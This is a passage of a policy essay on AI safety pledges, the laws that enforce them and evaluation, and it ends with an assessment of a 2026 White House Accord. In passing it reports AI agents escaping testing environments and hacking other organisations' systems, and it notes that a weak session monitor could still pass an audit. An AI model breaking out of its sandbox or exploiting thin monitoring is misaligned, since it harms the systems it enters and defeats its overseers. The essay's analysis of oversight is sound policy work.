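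thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first job on Amodei's list, and it is the one that matters most to somebody trying to find out whether a company has kept a pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a more mundane objection in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees tell each other what is going wrong.

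OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. All of this may be true. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company also links the programme to its promise of independent assessments in the White House Accord. The pilot may well be enough to meet that promise, but Altman had offered more.

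Even with full access, evaluators can run out of time. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer could exploit this without refusing any request, by handing over more records than the evaluators have time to read.

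### What one government can check about another

Governments have no evaluators inside each other's laboratories, so they have to check many of their promises to one another from outside. Arms control has always had this problem. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws the comparison with AI and adds that satellites could count the missiles limited by the SALT agreements but cannot measure how fast AI improves itself.

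| What a government might promise | Can outsiders check it unaided? |
|---|---|
| To fund a safety institute or pass a law | Yes, from budgets and statutes |
| To stop its companies releasing the weights of certain models | Mostly, since public weights are easy to find, though secret transfers are not |
| To limit the size of data centres | Partly, from satellite images and power supplies |
| To warn others of dangerous incidents | Only if an incident becomes public in some other way |
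| To limit the size of training runs | No, this needs inspections or records from the chips |
| To keep humans in control of military AI | No, this needs access to weapons software and to how commanders use it |
| To slow AI's work on improving AI | No, this needs continuing access to the developers |

Counting chips is a useful start. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of that size would take 29,000 chips about 100 days. An inspector who finds only 5,000 chips in a country can conclude that no such run could finish there within a year, because it would take about 19 months. In a country with 100,000 chips, the same run could finish in about a month, and from outside the building it would look much like ordinary commercial use.

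Chip-level records could fill that gap. In the usual proposal, each side declares its chips. The chips, or devices attached to them, keep tamper-resistant logs of their work and occasionally save a copy of the model in training. Inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen segments to see whether the declared work produces the saved result. This would let them confirm the size of a training run without watching all of it. The proposal fails if a country has undeclared chips or can falsify the logs. Also, neither government will want the other's inspectors to see its best models.

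In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. They concluded that together, these could eventually let states verify rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology was unbuilt or untested. That was still largely the case in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

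Until that work is done, promises about training runs or self-improvement rest largely on trust and intelligence agencies. A promise like the one Bessent described in Shenzhen, to involve humans in military decisions, would be hard to verify even with good chip records, because the records would show what a computer did but not whether an officer had considered the decision.

### Laws with penalties

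A government can, within its own borders, compel a company to answer. The EU, California and New York have passed frontier AI laws that make parts of the voluntary pledges mandatory.

| | EU AI Act (models with "systemic risk") | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; the European Commission can designate others | Above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue |
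| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
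| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subject. Its duties, thresholds and dates may differ from California's, so a reader judging a pledge there should check them in the text itself.

The EU's powers are the strongest of the three in the table. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its fines can also be much larger. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it could be fined up to about $390 million in the EU. A $1 million fine in California equals roughly 40 minutes of that revenue. A state penalty could still hurt a company through the publicity, or if a court found many violations.

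Companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first signatories, published by the Commission in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese company was on the list. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the law and prove its compliance some other way. The code also calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

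California's law has weaker penalties, but it takes the unusual step of making voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. If the company makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can no longer revise the text quietly. However, a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It cited competition, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, but the law gives every company it covers an incentive to promise less.

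#### Developers below the thresholds

Training compute is only loosely connected to danger, and the compute thresholds leave out many capable models. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active at each step, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its model of December 2024. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet V3 competed with the best American models of the time. Newer models are often larger, but a developer can save compute by training on the output of another developer's model.

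The California and New York laws also set a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Naver earns far more than that, mostly from search and other internet services, but neither law covers it unless it also trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. A start-up with $400 million of revenue that trained such a model would owe California incident reports and a report on each new model, but no safety framework, and the state's fines apply only to the larger companies. The usual argument for treating smaller companies more lightly is that paperwork burdens them most and that the most dangerous models have so far come from rich companies. That argument is reasonable for most start-ups but weak for a small developer that releases the weights of a model good at hacking. The American state laws therefore leave the pledge voluntary for many of the smaller signatories of the Seoul commitments.

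General law can still apply to safety pledges. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment, and he calls its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

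*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking a penalty of only $2,500 per violation. Attorney General Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. Neither claim in the suit depends on how much compute a company uses. If the deception claim succeeds, a small developer that publishes a false safety promise will have reason to fear a similar suit, even though no AI law required the promise.

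### Do pledges delay law or prepare it?

Critics think voluntary pledges mainly give governments an excuse to wait. The best recent evidence comes from the United States, where Donald Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and has indicated that he intends to let companies police themselves, CNBC reported. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the AI Safety Index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable alternative. If so, the public could end up without either pledges or laws to protect it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it.

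Companies have also tried to use voluntary agreements in place of state rules. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued that overlapping sets of rules would waste effort. That is a reasonable concern, but a federal testing agreement is voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty with a promise it was free to withdraw.

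The evidence that pledges can lead to laws is at least as good. California and New York require safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York both adopted the threshold. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to move from voluntary practice to law in the same way. In his second essay, he lists them among five principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first move towards following that framework. According to thezvi, he also intends the five principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal limits on what states can require.

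Companies' voluntary pledges gave California legislators wording for a law that could pass, but they may also have lowered what legislators thought they could ask for. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped both requirements and mostly made companies do what they had already promised. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even without the pledges, since he objected that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

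A company's lobbying gives some indication of which effect it wants. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company had already published a framework and its smaller competitors had not, so the endorsement served its interests as well as its principles. Even so, it was supporting a law that would let the state penalize it for breaking its own commitments. A developer that signs a pledge and then opposes a bill containing the same duties should be able to explain which part of the bill goes further than the pledge.

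## Whether signing changed conduct

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments introduced a duty to publish one, so its signature can't have been the cause. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between signatories and others that existed before anyone signed. Voluntary pledges are prone to such effects because a company that already meets the terms gives up the least by signing and has little reason to wait. Signatories can therefore have an excellent record even if the pledge changed nothing.

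von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a badly run drug trial. If people choose for themselves whether to take a new medicine, the sick will mostly take it and the healthy mostly won't. Comparing the two groups afterwards then shows more about who wanted the drug than about whether it works. Medical researchers solve this by assigning patients at random, but nobody hands out safety pledges or treaties by lottery.

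Experiments can come closer to a proper trial because the experimenters decide which groups may make pledges. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, most participants joined climate agreements, but this didn't lower emissions. The participants were not companies, so the result is only a hint about how companies would behave. Most of the useful evidence comes from real programmes and treaties whose members chose to join.

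### Easy promises are easily kept

By the early 1990s, a group of legal scholars and political scientists had noticed that states keep most of the treaties they sign, although hardly anyone punishes breaches. They concluded that enforcement matters little. They argued that breaches come mainly from unclear texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and that advice and negotiation can resolve these problems.

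Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding of high compliance but not the conclusion drawn from it. Governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties ask for little. The paper gives the analogy of a school-board member who wants to show that rehearsals waste money. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, and she finds that its orchestras make about as many mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that the cuts did no harm, without noticing that her orchestras have switched to easier music.

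She needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and his co-authors propose *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A nominal commitment has no depth, so even perfect compliance with it is not evidence that signing changed conduct.

Deeper agreements need more enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

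Several treaties fit this account. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40%. According to Downs and colleagues, most of the cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came before states had ratified it. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the early 1920s demanded much more, and Japan broke it repeatedly, often in secret. The START treaty fits less easily because it cut strategic warheads by about 40% without formal penalties, though the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

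The White House commitments of 2023 show a similar pattern within a single pledge. The table lists some of the 30 items that Wang and colleagues scored from published evidence.

| Item | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
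| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies advertise their models' capabilities even without a pledge, so the first item has almost no depth. The items with low scores mostly require specialist staff or the disclosure of something sensitive. But depth doesn't explain every score. Helping citizens understand AI would be fairly cheap, yet no company earned that point. This may be due more to a vague item and a strict scorer than to the companies' conduct.

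#### Can a shallow agreement deepen?

Defenders of modest agreements reply that these agreements are a start, and some have become much more demanding. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, but three years later the parties agreed to phase the gases out. World trade rules have also grown far stricter since the 1940s.

In both cases, penalties were an important part of the agreement. The Protocol restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside it. Under the old trade rules, a government accused of a breach could veto retaliation, and members authorised it only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, made retaliation automatic unless every member objects or the offender makes amends. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the tougher rules without this change. The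 argument for starting small is therefore sound but incomplete, and a reader should also check whether enforcement is growing along with the promises. California's move from voluntary safety frameworks to ones the state can enforce is a small example in AI.

The same commitment can also require more change from some signatories than from others. Anthropic had to change little to meet the Seoul deadline, while a start-up such as Magic had to write its first framework. A small company with a middling compliance record may therefore have changed more than a leading company with a perfect one. A small company's failure to comply is also less surprising, because compliance required more of it.

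### Two industry programmes

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme on safety and the environment. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice, but the codes set no targets for results. For example, a company could meet the requirement to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a velvet glove without an iron fist, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

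In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation worked. They used the reports on toxic releases that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Members polluted more than predicted, which is the opposite of the selection effect in Anthropic's case. A company with a poor record has more to gain from a respectable label. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. They therefore advise caution about the claim that membership made companies worse, though they found no sign of improvement from it either.

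The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the programme, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the outsiders. They add that members may have reported their releases more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

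The study's comparison of each firm with itself relies on companies that joined or left after the launch, so it is the part most relevant to late signatories. Joining made no noticeable difference to their emissions. The study is less informative about small signatories, because members were disproportionately large, well-known firms. It does give a reason not to assume that a small company that hasn't signed a pledge is careless.

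King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the self-regulation of American nuclear power stations, which a previous researcher had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's association also relied on peer pressure, but it could pass its findings to a government regulator with the power to close a plant, which the regulator once did. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and they note that the chemical programme was moving towards outside verification.

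#### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge, a programme for American electricity companies that ran from 1995 to 2000, allows a more direct comparison of early and late signatories. Each utility agreed with the Department of Energy on its own plan to limit greenhouse gas emissions. A utility could leave at any time and faced no penalty for missing its goal. The industry openly hoped the programme would make regulation unnecessary.

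Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 signed later, and 49 never did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated each utility's likelihood of joining early, late or not at all from factors such as its size, its efficiency, the political pressure in its state and its earlier spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether those likelihoods helped explain how much carbon dioxide each utility emitted per unit of electricity.

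The early joiners reduced their emissions significantly more than the utilities that stayed out, but the late joiners did not. Averaging the two groups hides this difference, because participants as a whole did no better than non-participants.

Before joining, the late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than either the early joiners or the utilities that never signed. They may have wanted to be associated with the early joiners. Nine months after the ceremony, an advocacy group had put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. By late 1996 the department was announcing impressive total pledges, so a newcomer could expect that nobody would notice if it didn't contribute.

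Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' behaviour "symbolic cooperation", meaning that they joined without improving more than outsiders. The term describes their results, so it doesn't establish that they signed chiefly to impress an audience. The study also doesn't fully prove that signing caused the early joiners' cuts. Its statistical correction depends on the data used, and managers who cared about the climate might have signed early and cut emissions anyway. The early joiners had also helped to write the rules and stood to earn credit for their cuts under a future law.

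The date of a signature is therefore worth noting, but it is weak evidence about any one company. Delmas and Montes-Sancho urge caution in applying their results to smaller firms, because they studied large ones. In AI, ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, compared with two of the four that joined later. That looks like the same pattern, but one more framework among the late joiners would have reversed it.

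### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its treaty, which includes a commitment to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary international payments. The IMF doesn't reward countries for accepting or punish them for declining. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that governments accept the article to reassure markets, because breaking a legal promise would harm their reputation. After controlling for economic and political conditions, she found that members that had accepted the article were up to 27% less likely than other members to restrict such payments.

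von Stein re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The raw difference is enormous. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But most of the improvement came before the signature. Beginning about four years ahead of it, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those four years they behaved much like countries that had already signed, and about two years after signing the share with restrictions rose a little.

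The IMF's procedure helps explain the timing. Its staff urged members to remove their restrictions before signing, so the treaty screened out countries that weren't ready. Some of what prepared a country to sign, such as its government's commitment to open markets, can't be observed directly. When von Stein used a statistical method designed to account for such hidden causes, little of the treaty's apparent effect remained.

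In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, their reply to von Stein, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that selection is a real problem but argue that a treaty can both screen the states that join and constrain their conduct afterwards. They also object that von Stein's method relies on strong statistical assumptions, and calculate that selection bias explains little of the gap between her result and Simmons's. Researchers have since re-analysed the data with other methods, so neither side's estimate should be treated as final.

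The date of signature is also an imperfect dividing line because a commitment can change conduct before it is signed. A government may remove its restrictions because it intends to sign a treaty. Similarly, an AI developer might hire security staff in the spring so that it can sign a pledge at a summit in the autumn. A study that starts counting in the autumn will treat the new staff as part of the company's earlier good conduct and underestimate the pledge's effect.

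The IMF case also complicates the lesson from Climate Challenge about late signatories. A country that accepted Article VIII late had often spent the intervening years getting ready, whereas a utility could join Climate Challenge late without having done anything. The difference is whether anyone checked what signatories had done before letting them join. If the hosts of an AI summit admitted only companies that had already published a framework, a small developer's late signature would be a good sign about its conduct, but it would still not show that the pledge had changed that conduct.

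#### Human rights treaties

In her 2002 article *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, fair trials and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after she allowed for other influences on their conduct, ratification was often associated with a worse record.

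Her explanation was that a treaty lets a government declare a position as well as accept a duty. If monitoring is weak, the declaration can satisfy critics, who then press less hard for real change. A symbolic safety pledge presents the same danger. However, the finding is a correlation, and governments facing a worsening situation may have had more reason to ratify.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found more encouraging effects, concentrated in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. Citizens there had serious abuses to complain about and enough freedom to use a treaty in court or in a campaign. The dissidents who quoted the Helsinki Final Act had such complaints but little of that freedom. If Simmons is right, a small state's signature can matter a lot when its courts, press or opposition can use the text against the government. The equivalent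 for a small AI developer might be employees who can speak publicly or a large customer that has written the pledge into its contract. Where no one can use a commitment in this way, it seems safer to share Hathaway's pessimism.

### The gaps between AI signatories

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for work on the safety of advanced models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories.

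All six Forum members were also among the first seven signatories, so the two gaps largely reflect the same companies and don't show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies more careful. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%, which is below the September average. Its score gives no sign that signing early helped a company outside the Forum, but one company can't settle the matter, especially one that lost most of its staff in 2024.

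The six are also some of the richest AI developers in the world, with large safety, legal and communications teams, so they would probably have published more than Cohere or Stability AI even if the White House had not asked for commitments. The two groups signed about two months apart, and both had more than 15 months before the scoring cut-off, so the first group's extra time can hardly explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

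Forum membership may have done some good. The Forum publishes technical reports to help companies carry out their commitments, and meetings between safety staff may spread useful methods, as the founders of Responsible Care hoped theirs would. But membership also raises a company's score directly, because one of the 30 items is whether the company belongs to a body that shares information about risks. Companies earned that point largely by belonging to the Forum, and it adds 3.3 percentage points to a company's score even if the company tests its models no more carefully than before.

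The larger obstacle is that all 16 companies in the study had signed and the scores describe them at a single date, so there is no comparison group or baseline. The scores can show which signatories had published more by the end of 2024, but not whether any of them would have published less without signing.

### Comparing before and after

A better test would score signatories and non-signatories on the same items before and after the pledge. Suppose it produced these invented average scores.

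| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Non-signatories | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Gap | 20 | 23 | +3 |

Signatories finished 23 points ahead of companies that signed nothing, but they were already 20 points ahead before anyone signed. Signatories' scores rose by 15 points and the other companies' by 12, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for safety documents or a new law was on the way. Signing can therefore account for at most 3 points, and only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

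Without the pledge, the signatories might not have improved at the same rate as the non-signatories. If they were already expanding their safety teams and would have gained 17 points anyway, signing reduced their gain by 2 points, to 15. The comparison can also understate the pledge's effect, as King and Lenox's suggestion about outsiders in the chemical industry implies. If 4 of the non-signatories' 12 points came from copying the signatories, companies would have gained only 8 points without the pledge, and its effect on the signatories would be 7 points. Several scores from before the signing would help show whether the two groups had been improving at the same rate.

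Measurement is another problem. On a list of 30 items, a change of 3 points is less than one item per company. Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed often enough that their disagreements could easily hide an effect of this size.

Existing AI scorecards don't supply the missing figures. The Future of Life Institute grades signatories and non-signatories alike, but its index began in December 2024, after both the White House and Seoul signings. Stanford's transparency index has changed its indicators between editions. Researchers could try to reconstruct earlier scores from archived company websites, but some of the obvious companies to compare with the first White House signatories were very new at the time of that signing. Mistral was three months old, and xAI had only just been announced. Governments were also writing AI rules during the same period, and those rules affected companies whether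 or not they had signed.

The dates of the safety frameworks are more helpful. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. Five companies in three countries are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks without the deadline, so the pledge very probably affected when they published. It may also have led some of them to write a framework they otherwise wouldn't have.

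The dates don't show whether the companies tested their models any differently. To find that out, an evaluator working inside a developer would have to compare the company's internal records from before and after it signed.

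## A worked assessment of the White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Nearly two dozen technology executives came to lunch at the White House that day, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), so most of the guests did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who did not. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign, so we can infer less from their not signing than from Britain's refusal to sign in Paris.

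The accord's text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Trump posted it on Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project, a non-governmental online archive of presidential documents, reproduces it. Making the text public is an improvement on the government's handling of its framework for reviewing new models, which it kept private. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about that secrecy.

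### What the wording obliges

The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits. Eastland points out that it only suggests companies "should" adopt them. But the closing sentence, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes, ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. Together, these passages amount to a promise, though a signatory's lawyer would probably rely on the word "should".

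The first layer is internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Because the monitoring covers training, a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house, as the 2023 wording arguably allowed. However, the controls need only be "robust", and the Accord doesn't specify who decides whether they are.

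The same layer contains the strictest clause in the document. It commits companies to a result, ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The clause followed a run of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Another such break-in would arguably violate the Accord, and the victim would have its own reasons to report it, as Hugging Face did in July.

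For the second layer, each company will "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. The Accord doesn't require this team to be separate from the engineers who built the controls, or give it power to stop a release.

In the third layer, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose it sets up a monitor to read 1% of its AI agents' sessions. An auditor could confirm that the monitor reliably reads 1%, and the company would pass, even if that is far too little to catch a dangerous agent.

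Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The Accord doesn't define "independent" for either the auditor or the committee. An independent auditor might be one that owns no shares in the developer, does no other business with it, or had no part in designing its controls. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, would fail a ban on other business but might pass the other tests. American stock exchanges have rules on which directors count as independent, but the Accord doesn't refer to them. Even a director who meets a formal definition may have little independence where one person controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because that person can replace a director who displeases him.

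The scope is equally loose, because the layers apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models" but don't define a frontier model. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order signed the same day directed the government to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but the companies' duties don't depend on that term. The lack of a definition for frontier models matters most for Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that others use for training but also releases its own models. If Nvidia decides that none of its models are frontier models, it can comply with all four layers without doing anything.

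The original text also sets no dates, does not require audit results to be published and has no procedure for leaving. It has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high, so a company could find a serious problem, begin fixing it and release the model before finishing. Trump rejects calls for a slowdown because, he says, the United States must stay ahead of China, so he probably would not have signed anything stronger.

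### What each side gains at home

Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails on AI. Trump had spent weeks arguing against stricter guardrails. He had called people who raised safety concerns "Traitors", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*, and one analysis found that critical replies from his own Truth Social followers outnumbered supportive ones by nearly four to one. People who reply to posts are a poor sample of voters, but a president may still notice them. After the signing, a reporter asked whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans in November. He answered that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", according to Hindustan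 Times' *‘President of the Unites States’*.

The Accord let Trump respond to public worry without a new law. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the outcome to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Even the conservative Western Journal's sympathetic account, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), opens by describing an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation".

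The administration did make some concessions, however. Its officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review models, partly because many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters often favour slowing AI. Eastland writes that those ties could have made outside evaluators a "nonstarter" with Trump, so Trump changed his position when he endorsed such evaluators. His officials also met the companies again a month after the election, which they had little reason to do if they cared only about votes.

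The companies' largest gain is probably influence over future rules. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The six signatories are therefore well placed to draft the standards that a later law might adopt, while smaller developers are not part of the meetings.

They also gain some credibility. The Accord claims that its four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and Zuckerberg made the same point in a post that The Western Journal quotes. A favourable audit could also help a company in court, for example if it were accused of ignoring warnings about its agents. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to bring in outside evaluators, so the Accord also appealed to them because it asked rivals to take on a similar burden.

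### The case for a modest start

The fullest defence of the Accord is *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive for a technology that changes this quickly. The Accord lets companies design their own controls and has a specialist examine them before any harm occurs. If something goes wrong, the audit records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Companies can also choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one.

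Cato also thinks the Accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deception. This is plausible, but it would be difficult to prove that a company's claim to have "robust" controls was false, and much easier to prove that it had not hired an auditor it claimed to have hired. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, and the president, who appoints its members, signed the Accord.

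Cato also has serious doubts about the Accord, which doesn't specify what sanctions the government could impose or whether a clean audit would protect a company from them. This leaves the executive branch free to punish one company harshly and ignore another. A developer that becomes important next year will not have signed anything, although courts might eventually treat the four layers as standard practice for the whole industry.

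### What it costs, and Desai's objection

Signing was cheap for companies of this size. Six outside evaluators at $1 million each per year, which is probably a generous estimate, would cost $6 million, less than three hours' revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. Acting on a bad finding could cost far more in delayed products and lost sales, but the Accord lets the company decide whether to act. A careless developer could therefore have signed almost as readily as a careful one, so the signature alone is not much of a costly signal.

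The third layer would be harder to fake if the Accord set standards for auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not specify who is competent to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

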